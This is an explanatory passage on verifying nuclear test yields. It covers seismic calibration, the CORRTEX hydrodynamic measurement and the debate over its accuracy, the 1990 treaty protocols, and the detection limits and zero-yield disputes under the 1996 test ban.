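Putting in 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 gives 1.33, the figure the agency reported. Even the seismic moment, which gives a poor estimate by itself, slightly improves the combined estimate.

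Most seismologists thought that the combined method, using stations outside the Soviet Union, would estimate the yields of Soviet tests of around 150 kt to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6. This was less accurate than the Nevada figure of about 1.3 because the offset between the sites was not known exactly. By the rule above, with b at 0.75, an uncertainty of only about 0.1 magnitude units in the site correction is enough to raise the factor from 1.33 to 1.5 or 1.6. Calibrating the Soviet site would reduce the factor to about 1.3. Soviet seismologists told their American colleagues that they could estimate yields at their own site to within a factor of 1.2.

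These figures hold only for large explosions. Below about 50 kt, Lg waves and surface waves may be too weak to reach stations outside the Soviet Union, so the combined method would need stations inside it. Below 10 kt, the way explosions transmit energy to the rock varies more from test to test, and the uncertainty may remain larger whatever the verifier does.

### What calibration needs from the monitored side

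Calibration requires explosions of known yield in each geologically distinct part of a test site, and only the country that owns the site can carry them out. That country must then keep its tests within the calibrated areas.

The protocol to the 1974 treaty addressed this problem by requiring each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each geophysically distinct testing area. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, which the Senate withheld partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. Without ratification, the United States did not get the data that might have reduced those doubts.

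The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other declared, so many experts doubted the value of the data. A false declaration would have helped a side cheat. If the Soviet Union had exploded 150 kt and declared it as 100 kt, American analysts calibrating with that figure would have estimated every later yield a third too low, and they would have taken a 225 kt test for one of 150 kt.

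The verifier therefore needs its own measurement of the calibration explosions, or a device whose yield it already knows. The countries could exchange devices, so that the United States would know the yield of a bomb it had supplied for an explosion in Kazakhstan. Analysing the radioactive products of an explosion is accurate to about 10%, but like hydrodynamic measurement it requires access to the site, and it can also reveal how the weapon works. The verifier may have to send inspectors to the calibration explosions even if it wants to do without them in later years.

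Under a 1986 agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, scientists from both countries set up seismic stations around the American and Soviet test sites. The Soviet side also set off chemical explosions of known size near its site, and a station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one of only 0.01 kt. These explosions helped to show how well the rock carried seismic waves. But the treaty limit of 150 kt is 15,000 times larger than 0.01 kt, and a correction that is right for such small explosions may not be right at the limit.

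A single calibration explosion may not be enough even for one test site. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* compiles data on 96 Shagan River explosions from 1965 to 1988 and compares their P waves with their Lg waves. For the same Lg magnitude, explosions in the south-west of the site had P-wave magnitudes about 0.15 higher than explosions in the north-east. Focusing of P waves in the mantle is the likely cause, according to the paper, although an error in the Lg magnitudes could not be completely ruled out. If focusing is the cause, an analyst who calibrated P waves on one side and applied the result to the other would misjudge yields by a factor of about 1.6.

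Lg magnitudes from the NORSAR array in Norway and the Gräfenberg array in West Germany agreed closely for 54 explosions. For the 35 with the best data, the scatter was about 0.03 magnitude units, which corresponds to roughly 10% in yield. Seismologists could therefore tell with some confidence that one Soviet test was larger than another, but they remained unsure how many kilotons either was, because estimating absolute yields required at least one yield they could trust.

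In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that American scientists come to its test site and measure an explosion with both seismic and hydrodynamic methods, and that Soviet scientists do the same in Nevada. By December it had accepted CORRTEX, the American hydrodynamic technique, for one or two such explosions. Teams from each country visited the other's site in January 1988 to prepare.

Sykes and Göran Ekström used seismic data to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion of September 14, 1988, at 113 kt, close to the on-site measurement. If their correction for the offset had been wrong by 0.15 magnitude units, an estimate from P waves would have been off by a factor of about 1.6. The agreement therefore supports the larger corrections that Sykes and others had argued for over the smaller ones that had made Soviet tests look illegal.

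One explosion can't establish how uncertain a method is, though. A method good only to a factor of two would still come within 5% of the true yield about one time in nine, and a method good to a factor of 1.3 a little more than one time in four. The on-site measurement also has some error. The experiment did provide a second trustworthy calibration point for Shagan River, this one from an explosion that American scientists had measured themselves.

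## Hydrodynamic yield measurement and the dispute over it

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed the Soviet Union to let American crews measure its larger tests on site. The crews would use hydrodynamic yield measurement, which estimates an explosion's size from the speed of the shock wave in the surrounding rock. The method needs no correction for the mantle under the test site, because the crew measures the shock wave within a few tens of metres of the explosion. But the host has to announce the explosion weeks ahead and let the other side drill next to it. The method can therefore help to verify a cap but not a ban, and by 1988 some American critics had concluded that officials liked it for that reason.

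### From shock wave to yield

A nuclear device reaches about ten million degrees within roughly a microsecond. The hot gas drives a shock wave outward, with a thin front at which the pressure in the rock jumps. Lamb calculated the pressures for a 150 kt explosion in granite. When the front is 5 metres out, after about 80 microseconds, the pressure behind it is some 10 million atmospheres. Rock under such pressure flows like a liquid, hence the term "hydrodynamic". At 30 metres, after 3 milliseconds, the pressure has dropped to about 150,000 atmospheres, and the strength of the rock begins to matter again.

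A larger explosion has a faster front because it puts more energy into the same rock. By the time the front is 10 metres out, it has swept up all the rock within 10 metres, whatever the yield. Twice the energy makes that rock move about 1.4 times as fast, and the faster the rock behind the front moves, the faster the front advances. Lamb's simplified model puts this in one equation:

D = A × (1 + (R0 / R)^1.5)

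D is the speed of the shock front and R is its distance from the centre. A is the speed to which the front eventually slows, 2.8 kilometres per second for granite in this model. R0 is a distance that grows with the cube root of the yield, from 3.8 metres at 1 kt to 20 metres at 150 kt. At 10 metres, the front of a 150 kt explosion moves at about 10.7 kilometres per second and that of a 75 kt explosion at about 8.4. At 60 metres the modelled speeds are 3.3 and 3.2, too close to tell apart in practice, so the sensor has to be near the device.

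The American technique was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. The crew drills a "satellite" hole parallel to the one that holds the device, but slightly deeper, and lowers a coaxial cable into it. The shock front crushes the cable, first at the point nearest the device and then further up. Every 10 to 90 microseconds, a recorder at the surface sends an electrical pulse down the cable. The pulse reflects off the crushed point, and its travel time gives the length of cable still intact, which locates the crushed point to within about 5 centimetres. Timing starts when the recorder picks up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion.

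Geometry then gives the radius of the front:

R = √(d² + s²)

Here d is the distance between the device and the cable, and s is the length of cable crushed so far above the nearest point. If the cable is 10 metres from the device and the front has crushed 10 metres of it, the front is about 14 metres from the device. Each pulse adds a point to a curve of radius against time.

In the last step, the analyst fits a formula to the curve. The administration proposed to use the Los Alamos Formula, which takes its name from the weapons laboratory in New Mexico:

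R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

W is the yield in kilotons, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds, and R is in metres. Solved for the yield, it becomes

W = (R / (6.29 × t^0.475))^5.71

After one millisecond, the shock front of a 150 kt explosion should be 15.1 metres out, and that of a 300 kt explosion 17.1 metres. Doubling the yield moves the front by only 2 metres, so a small error in distance becomes a large error in yield. An analyst who measures 16.1 metres instead of 15.1 will estimate about 215 kt instead of 150. Lamb estimates that a one-metre error typically changes the result by about 50 kt for yields near the limit. Because of this sensitivity, and because a cable that wanders inside its hole can also distort the result, American crews surveyed their holes with lasers or gyroscopes.

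The formula has no term for the type of rock. It works because, in the rocks where American weapons scientists had tested, the radius of the shock front hardly depends on the rock during one short interval. For a 150 kt explosion, that interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds, when the front is 11 to 24 metres out. The scientists had found this by experience, and almost all of the rocks were in Nevada and most were silicates. According to Lamb, the physical reason was not well understood. The State Department said the measurement falls in the "strong shock" region close to the device, where all rocks behave much alike, but Lamb's calculations put the front well outside that region by then. In some other rocks the radius during the same interval is very different, and the formula gives wrong yields. A verifier therefore has to know that the rock at a foreign site resembles the rock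 in Nevada, much as a seismologist has to know about the mantle.

The analyst also has to choose the right interval of the curve, which depends on the yield the analyst is trying to find. The usual solution is to guess a yield, calculate, move the interval and repeat. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) illustrates the risk with Piledriver, a 62 kt American test in granite. Averaging the estimates over an interval of 4.5 milliseconds gives 110 kt, while a somewhat narrower interval, chosen from experience with that rock and that size of test, gives 60 kt.

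### How accurate it was

In 1986 the State Department claimed that the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.15 for Nevada tests above 50 kt, compared with radiochemical analysis of the explosion's radioactive products. It expected a factor of 1.3 at the Soviet site at Shagan River. Both figures are at 95% confidence. By the Los Alamos Formula, changing the yield by a factor of 1.3 changes the radius of the shock front at a given moment by less than 5%, or about 70 centimetres when the front is 15 metres out. Some scientists who knew the method thought the true uncertainty at the Soviet site could be somewhat larger.

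These figures rested on limited evidence. American crews had used CORRTEX on about 100 tests, but nearly always with the cable in the same hole as the device. Van der Vink and Paine count only four satellite-hole experiments behind the prediction of 1.3, all in Nevada. Lamb found that nobody had systematically reviewed the method's accuracy, and that the two constants in the formula had changed enough over the years to shift yield estimates by tens of percent.

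The layout of the test can also distort the cable's reading. The formula assumes that the shock wave spreads as a sphere from a point, but the device sits in a canister with its measuring equipment, and the canister can be up to 15 metres long. A long canister can produce a shock front that is cylindrical at first, so the cable registers only part of the yield. Van der Vink and Paine cite later calculations in which placing the device at one end of its canister changed the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Tests in tunnels are harder still to measure, because energy can travel along the tunnel and crush the cable before the wave in the rock arrives.

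Designers know the layout of their own tests and can allow for it, but a foreign verifier knows only what the host discloses, and the host may have reasons to mislead. This is the main argument for treating the uncertainty factor of 1.3 as dependent on the host's cooperation, and the factor of 1.15 as applying only to American tests measured by American crews.

### What the host has to accept

The testing country must give notice early enough for the satellite hole to be drilled, which typically takes eight to ten weeks. To apply the formula at 150 kt, the crew has to keep the bottom of the hole within about 10 metres of the device, about 650 metres down. Soviet officials said in 1988 that they did not have the equipment to drill that precisely, so the United States flew its own rig, crew and other drilling gear to Kazakhstan in seven C-5 military transport aircraft.

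Verifiers would also need rock samples. They could examine rock from their own hole, but Lamb recommended that they also watch the host drill the main hole and take samples from its walls. The host would have to accept limits on canister length and hole width, and fill the hole with agreed materials. The American weapons laboratories studied these limits and found them manageable for the tests they planned over the next several years. Weapons that direct their energy in a beam posed more of a problem because their canisters and instruments were larger.

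Hydrodynamic measurement would put dozens of foreign staff at the test site for around ten weeks before each measured explosion. They would see the preparations and have to inspect the outside of the canister, which could reveal secrets about some designs. The cables can also pick up the electromagnetic pulse, and a detailed analysis of the pulse would reveal how the weapon works. CORRTEX recorders were built to ignore that information, and the United States could insist that Soviet equipment in Nevada do the same. The protocol to the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions had already set a precedent by allowing hydrodynamic measurement of salvos with a planned total yield above 150 kt.

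The requirements are harder to meet at lower yields, because the useful interval moves closer to the device. At 10 kt it begins when the front is 4.5 metres out and ends at 9.7 metres, so the satellite hole has to come within about 4 metres of the device. A survey error of one metre at the start of that interval changes the estimate by about 13 kt, more than the yield itself. Lamb judged that drilling two to five metres from the main hole, at a typical depth of 250 metres, was at or beyond the limits of the technology. A canister of ordinary size would also distort much of the measurement.

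Small tests often take place in soft ground, where the formula can fail even with a good survey. Lamb applied the formula to data from a small American test in alluvium, the loose sediment that fills desert valleys, and got an average estimate of about 60% of the true yield. With that error, a test of nearly 17 kt would appear to comply with a 10 kt cap. He concluded that nobody could use the method with confidence for a cap lower than several tens of kilotons, although more research might solve some of the problems. He considered the method irrelevant to monitoring a comprehensive ban.

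### Kearsarge

The first American test that the Soviets monitored produced an awkward result for CORRTEX. Under the Joint Verification Experiment, whose agreement and annex ran to 105 pages, each government let the other measure one explosion at its test site. The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, with cables in both the main hole and a satellite hole.

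According to press reports that Lamb cites, planners expected the test to yield about 140 kt, and the American seismic network's estimate matched. Measurements from one cable gave slightly more than 150 kt, and those from the other gave slightly more than 160 kt. Van der Vink and Paine report that the *Washington Post* gave a range of 155 to 163 kt. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kt, and ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty.

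Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140 kt and the method was accurate to a factor of 1.15, a single reading above 160 kt should occur about one time in 40. He put the chance of one reading above 150 kt and the other above 160 kt at about one in 300. That second estimate treats the errors of the two cables as independent, a generous assumption, since both cables responded to the same shock wave in the same rock. If the factor was really 1.3, a reading above 160 kt would occur about one time in six and would not be surprising.

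Kearsarge is stronger evidence against the claim of 1.15 than against the claim of 1.3, but one explosion can't settle either. The true yield may also have been above 140 kt, because designers can't predict yields exactly. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to make a radiochemical estimate to find out.

The experiment had no independent standard, because one hydrodynamic measurement was judged against another. The Soviet Union had at first proposed that each side bring its own device to the other's site, so that the visitors would know the yield in advance. Instead, each country exploded its own device at its own site, and the two sides agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the main hole as the true yield.

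### Was a factor of 1.3 necessary?

The administration argued that remote seismic methods did not provide "the accuracy required for effective verification of compliance". *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, set out the same reasoning and described hydrodynamics as the alternative Washington had seized on. Officials also called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement. Lamb rejects the word, as do van der Vink and Paine, because CORRTEX's crushed cable and a distant seismometer both record the motion of rock, from which an analyst has to infer the yield.

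Robert Barker, the chief American negotiator, gave Congress a military reason for wanting better accuracy. Soviet missile warheads had become smaller since 1974, and most of those on intercontinental missiles had yields of around 500 kt. Illegal tests at 300 to 450 kt could therefore help Soviet designers more than they would have in 1974.

How much accuracy would it take to catch a test of that size? If the verifier again accuses only on a reading that a lawful 150 kt test would exceed one time in 40, the chance that a single illegal test escapes accusation is as follows:

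| True yield | Factor of 2 (accuse above 300 kt) | Factor of 1.5 (accuse above 225 kt) | Factor of 1.3 (accuse above 195 kt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 kt | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| 225 kt | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| 300 kt | 50% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 450 kt | 13% | under 0.1% | practically zero |

Barker's concern about a factor-of-two uncertainty was reasonable, because a country could fire a single 300 kt test with an even chance of avoiding an accusation. But most of the improvement in detecting violations at 300 kt and above comes from reducing the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5, which most seismologists thought they could already reach with stations outside the Soviet Union. Reducing it further to 1.3 mainly helps to catch tests of around 200 to 250 kt. To justify routine drilling at every large test, the administration needed to explain why violations of that size mattered.

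Lamb could not find such an explanation. He asked whether officials had chosen 1.3 after weighing the costs and benefits of different levels of accuracy, or had simply taken the best figure they thought CORRTEX could deliver. In *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990), Thomas Cochran, a senior scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the extra accuracy was "completely unnecessary for national security", partly because designers can certify a warhead without testing it at full yield.

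The history of the limit supports the critics, since nothing in it suggests that a test became dangerous at 151 kt, or even at 200. According to van der Vink and Paine, the head of the American arms control agency recommended a cap of 75 kt in 1974, and Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 kt because the Secretary of Defense insisted on it. Both countries also had almost two years to test larger warheads before the cap took effect. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory testified in 1987 that the United States had used the time to collect data for its next generation of strategic warheads, and that he assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

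The administration's better argument was that seismic estimates might be biased. The seismic factor of 1.5 assumed that American analysts had the right correction for Soviet rock, and in 1987 no independent measurement at the site had confirmed that correction. CORRTEX could provide one. The critics agreed, but thought this required only a few calibration shots, not drilling at every large test. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology would do about as well as CORRTEX once the site had been calibrated, and noted that seismic stations could also monitor smaller tests.

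Administration witnesses told a House subcommittee in June 1988 that the Office's study was "flawed" but supplied no technical evidence when the committee asked for it. That reflects badly on the witnesses, but the administration's critics weren't fully independent of one another. Van der Vink had directed the Office's study, Lamb had worked on it as a contractor, and Paine and Cochran both worked for the NRDC.

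Later data favoured the seismologists. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many old tests, and a station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of them. All four Lg estimates fell within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. Cochran claimed, based on at least ten tests, that Lg waves recorded at stations inside or near the Soviet Union gave yields with an uncertainty of about 15%. Outsiders could not check that figure, because the American government kept six of the ten yields secret.

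### Delay as a motive

Some critics believed that the demand for CORRTEX had little to do with the 150 kt limit. While the two sides negotiated over a method that works only for announced tests, they were not negotiating a comprehensive ban, which the Reagan administration opposed. Cochran called the demand a "successful political tactic". Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a ban exaggerated the weakness of seismic methods to slow progress towards one.

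Their most quoted evidence is an article by Frank Gaffney in *Defense News* of September 5, 1988. Gaffney had recently left the Pentagon, where he had been Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear forces and arms control policy. He wrote that the more time negotiators wasted on monitoring methods that were irrelevant to a ban, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one. Cochran quotes this sentence as strong evidence of the administration's purpose.

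Van der Vink and Paine print a longer version of the passage, which changes its meaning. Gaffney was describing people in the government who hoped to slow further limits and saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. He introduced the sentence with "The thinking goes like this". He was well placed to know what his colleagues thought, so the passage is good evidence that some officials reasoned this way, but weaker evidence that the President adopted the proposal for this reason. *Scientific American* reported in October 1988 that unnamed White House officials had admitted to a similar aim, which was to take momentum away from supporters of a ban by creating an appearance of progress.

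The administration's decisions not to collect seismic data in the Soviet Union are hard to explain if it only wanted the best estimate of Soviet yields. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations there, and Soviet officials seemed willing. The White House rejected the plan, even though the administration was complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 it told a House committee that setting up such stations to compare their data with CORRTEX would serve "no practical purpose". According to Lamb, the United States also chose not to collect seismic data near the Soviet test site during the joint experiment there that September, because it strongly advocated hydrodynamic methods.

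Van der Vink and Paine also cite a 1979 offer by the United States to put a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, which it dropped after the Soviet Union accepted. This example does not fit their theory. The Carter administration was still negotiating for a comprehensive ban, and it withdrew the equipment because of export controls imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

There are several reasons to doubt that delay was the main purpose. The two countries were observing a treaty that capped the size of tests, so it was natural to propose a tool that only measures size. The administration also had no need to hide its opposition to a ban, since it openly declined to resume the negotiations that had adjourned in 1980 and refused to join the testing moratorium that the Soviet Union began in August 1985 and kept up for 19 months. In September 1987 it agreed with Moscow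 to negotiate further limits step by step once the two older treaties had been ratified. A government that wanted only delay might have avoided that promise, though it could also have made it expecting ratification to take years.

Supporters of a comprehensive test ban had also delayed the treaties. President Carter withdrew both from the Senate because he considered them a distraction from such a ban, and because opponents could have attached conditions that would block it. The Soviet government eventually accepted CORRTEX. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Moscow had not wanted "to offend" Washington while the two were negotiating cuts in strategic and conventional forces.

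This evidence indicates that some American officials welcomed the delay, and the refusal of seismic data suggests that their view influenced policy. It does not show that the technical worry was invented. In 1983, with no calibration and the agencies still relying mostly on P waves, an uncertainty of a factor of two fairly described how well the government could estimate yields. By 1988, better seismic methods were available and calibration was on offer, so that uncertainty was much harder to defend as a reason for making CORRTEX routine.

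Lamb worried that the public might come to see a factor of 1.3 as the minimum standard for any test limit, or CORRTEX as a necessary part of one. A lower cap, such as 10 kt, would then look impossible to verify, because CORRTEX does not work at low yields. The standard set for a 150 kt cap could thus block the lower one, even if no one intended that.

### The 1990 protocols

In the end the negotiators allowed both methods. They attached new protocols to the two treaties without changing the treaties themselves. The protocol on peaceful explosions bears the date June 1, 1990, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes* (1993). The protocol on weapon tests, as the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces it, ties the verifier's rights to the yield that the testing country plans:

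| Planned yield of a weapon test | What the verifier may do |
|---|---|
| Above 35 kt | Inspect the site and take rock samples |
| Above 50 kt | Measure the yield hydrodynamically, or inspect the site instead |
| Above 50 kt | Also measure the yield seismically, at designated stations in the testing country |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) gives the same two levels. The 50 kt level matches the range in which the State Department had claimed good accuracy for CORRTEX.

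Under the protocol, if a country carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kt in any of the first five years, the other could use the hydrodynamic method on two of that year's largest tests. From the sixth year on, the requirement fell to one test a year. This let the verifier keep collecting calibrated data even if the host never approached the limit.

Other clauses deal with weaknesses of the method. For a test with an unusual layout and a planned yield above 50 kt, the verifier could demand a "reference test" of standard layout, measure it with cables and compare the two tests' seismic signals. When a hydrodynamically measured test included several explosions, their canisters had to be at least 50 metres apart. Because a large cavity muffles seismic waves, a country could not fire a test of more than 35 kt in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres unless the other side agreed on how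 to verify it. If the host raised a planned yield from below 50 kt to above it, the verifier could revise its decision on monitoring, and the host then had to wait 180 days before firing.

Each of these rights depends on the yield that the testing country declares. A country could plan a 200 kt test and declare 45 kt. But even a distant seismic network accurate only to a factor of two would measure a 150 kt explosion as 50 kt or less only about one time in a thousand, and a 200 kt explosion even less often. Remote seismology was therefore accurate enough to expose a grossly false declaration, while the cables measured honestly declared tests near the limit.

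Cochran estimated that running a network of seismic stations in the Soviet Union for a year cost a fraction of what one hydrodynamic measurement there cost, and the stations recorded every test, large or small. He still urged the Senate to approve the treaties quickly because he thought more argument over accuracy would only prolong the delay.

The Senate gave its consent unanimously on September 25, 1990. Its resolution endorsed both continued weapon testing and negotiations towards a comprehensive ban. President Bush had told the senators that he wanted a period of experience with the new protocols before he would consider further limits, but he did not say how long.

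The Soviet Union held its last test on October 24, 1990, at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. The treaty entered into force seven weeks later, and the verifiers' new rights applied only to tests held at least 200 days after that. The United States therefore never used CORRTEX under the protocol to measure a Soviet test.

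## When a ban is the harder rule to verify

Under the 1996 test ban, verifiers don't have to measure yields, but they still have to detect an explosion and determine that it was nuclear. Seismologists can do this with little effort for a 150 kt explosion, but may not be able to for one equivalent to a few tonnes of TNT.

### The detection floor

Every monitoring network has a detection floor, a yield below which analysts can't reliably tell an explosion from background noise. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1988 that, under a total ban, some explosions would always be too small for seismologists to monitor with high confidence. It did not think this ruled out a ban. A government could still accept one if it expected to gain more from the ban than it would lose from missing small tests.

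Monitoring can now detect smaller explosions than it could then. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System, which has 307 certified stations and laboratories out of a planned 337. They record seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. On February 17, 2026, the CTBTO (2026) said the network could identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT (0.5 kt) or more, a threshold 300 times lower than the old cap of 150 kt.

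Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, explained that figure in an interview with the Russian journalist Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. The network was planned to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes, and it can now detect 500 tonnes anywhere in the world. Floyd expects it to become more sensitive, but he said it would never detect yields near zero because it wasn't designed to.

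Other published figures are lower because they apply only to certain places. Péczeli and Goodwin (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*, cite an estimate that in parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa, where seismic waves travel well, the network has a 90% chance of detecting an explosion of 90 tonnes. At known test sites, the smallest detectable explosion may be a few tonnes or less. Waves from the same place follow the same paths through the Earth, so a new explosion at an old site produces a record similar in shape to earlier ones. Analysts can search for that shape in data where noise would otherwise hide the signal. This method needs records of earlier explosions, so it helps much less if a country tests somewhere new.

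The 500-tonne figure describes what analysts can identify. The network's instruments also pick up much smaller events, but analysts often can't say what caused them.

### Small explosions among earthquakes and mine blasts

Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each drop of one unit in magnitude. A 150 kt explosion at the main Soviet test site had a magnitude of about 6.1. If the relation between magnitude and yield at that site held down to 0.5 kt, a 0.5 kt explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2. Earthquakes of magnitude 4.2 are about 70 times as common as those of magnitude 6.1, so analysts have many more events to rule out.

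Analysts also have less evidence about each small event. Comparing compressional waves with shear waves works best with stations in several directions, since an earthquake sends out stronger waves in some directions than in others. A small event may register only at the nearest stations. By convention, analysts who calculate the network's detection threshold require a signal at three well-placed stations.

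Even if analysts establish that an event was an explosion, it may have been legal. The treaty doesn't forbid chemical explosions, which mines and quarries set off routinely. Mining companies usually fire large blasts as a rapid series of smaller ones, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the seismic record. But a blast without that pattern isn't necessarily nuclear, because some companies may fire all their charges at once.

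Radioactive gas is much better evidence. Nuclear explosions produce radioactive xenon, which doesn't react with the surrounding rock and can seep into the air. If a station detects some and analysts can trace it to the explosion, they have shown that the explosion was nuclear. However, a well-sealed test may leak nothing, and nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon. Péczeli and Goodwin note that this background is growing and can be hard to distinguish from the gas of a suspected test.

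A country can also weaken the seismic signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. Decoupling is difficult and expensive, and the tester can't be sure how well it will work. The Office of Technology Assessment considered it implausible above 10 kt but a serious problem for explosions of a few kilotons or less, because the muffled signal might resemble that of an industrial blast.

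As the National Academies explain, the treaty leaves it to member states, not the CTBTO, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and they can add their own intelligence to the network's data. American monitoring is better than the CTBTO's, but most of it is secret, so the United States can't easily use it to persuade other governments.

Once the treaty is in force, member states could ask for consultations and then for an on-site inspection. Floyd described an exercise in Namibia in which about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection, with some of them playing the inspected state. Unlike the CORRTEX crews, these inspectors would arrive after the event and look for evidence that an explosion had taken place and was nuclear.

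### What counts as zero

The 1996 treaty forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one. According to Péczeli and Goodwin, US State Department diplomats wrote the American definition, the "zero-yield" standard, which covers any explosion that produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction".

In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Suppose that each fission causes k further fissions on average. If a reaction begins with N0 fissions, the number after n generations is

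N = N0 × k^n

The reaction is subcritical and dies out when k is below 1, and it is supercritical and grows when k is above 1. After 100 generations, the number of neutrons is less than 3 in 100,000 of the original if k is 0.9, and nearly 14,000 times the original if k is 1.1.

A subcritical reaction still releases some nuclear energy before it dies out. If it starts with N0 fissions and each fission causes k more on average, the total is N0 / (1 − k), which is ten times the starting number if k is 0.9 and a hundred times if k is 0.99. The American standard sets the boundary at k = 1, so it allows a small release of nuclear energy.

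In subcritical experiments in Nevada, American weapon scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium inside a sealed vessel and check that the metal behaves as their models predict. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel (2023), in *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield*, calculate that planned experiments with added neutrons would release about 0.3 joules of fission energy, roughly the energy of a tenth of a milligram of TNT.

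Between 1958 and 1961, the United States also carried out "hydronuclear" tests, which are very small supercritical tests, to find out whether certain warheads would produce a nuclear yield if their explosive went off by accident. The scientists kept the fission energy below that of about half a kilogram of TNT. That limit is several million times the energy of a planned subcritical experiment, but a millionth of the 500 tonnes that the monitoring network can identify. The chemical explosive usually releases far more energy than the fission does, so a seismometer would mainly record the chemical explosion.

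To enforce the zero-yield standard, a verifier would need access to measure a quantity close to a limit, as under a cap. Péczeli and Goodwin think the best way to rule out a supercritical reaction is to have "someone in the room" during the experiment.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and his colleagues propose that inspectors instead measure gamma rays from the radioactive material left in the steel vessel and calculate how much fission took place. Inspectors could do this months or years after the experiment. Supercritical tests usually release so much more energy than subcritical ones that even a rough measurement might be enough to tell them apart. But the host would have to announce its experiments and keep the used vessels available instead of burying them, and inspectors would need to monitor the tunnel entrances so that no vessel went missing.

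In June 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American nuclear weapons agency, offered to let foreign observers monitor American subcritical experiments and said she was open to mutual visits with radiation detectors. By mid-October, Russia and China had not replied, and the United States had not sent a formal written proposal.

In public, the governments describe the rule in broadly the same way. In 1996, the Russian ambassador to the negotiations said the treaty banned nuclear explosions "without any thresholds", and the Chinese ambassador also said it had no threshold. But Péczeli and Goodwin report, from an interview with a former Livermore director, that Russian weapon scientists said in the 1990s that anything undetectable was allowed. That is one American's recollection, so it is weak evidence of Russian policy. A government that took this view would be treating the ban as a cap set at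 the lowest detectable yield.

### Accusations against Russia and China

In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. The State Department was more definite in 2020, reporting that some Russian activities since 1996 had failed to meet the standard, but it kept the evidence secret. A group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) responded to the first accusation by stressing that all the signatories understood the treaty to mean zero yield. Their response addressed any doubt about what the rule meant, but not whether Russia had broken it.

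Russia and China both reject President Trump's 2025 accusation. Russia has warned that it will conduct nuclear tests if the United States does, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and his colleagues suggest a practical reason why Russia or China might run supercritical tests. Scientists can measure the behaviour of compressed plutonium much more easily when the chain reaction grows, because a growing reaction gives off far more gamma rays. The United States is spending more than $2 billion on equipment to learn similar things from subcritical experiments. A country that didn't want to pay for such equipment might run slightly supercritical tests instead.

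The accusation against China is more specific, so outsiders can partly check it. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He added that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its testing. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing.

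The CTBTO (2026) said the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) listed three possible explanations: the event was too small for the network to detect, the network's analysts had missed it, or there had been no event.

According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said eleven days later that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. He thought it was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion. Earthquakes of magnitude 2.75 are more than 2,000 times as common as those of magnitude 6.1.

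The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation said it could not confidently assess their cause from its data alone. The coordinates it published are about 60 kilometres apart, which doesn't fit well with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, although analysts often can't locate such weak events precisely.

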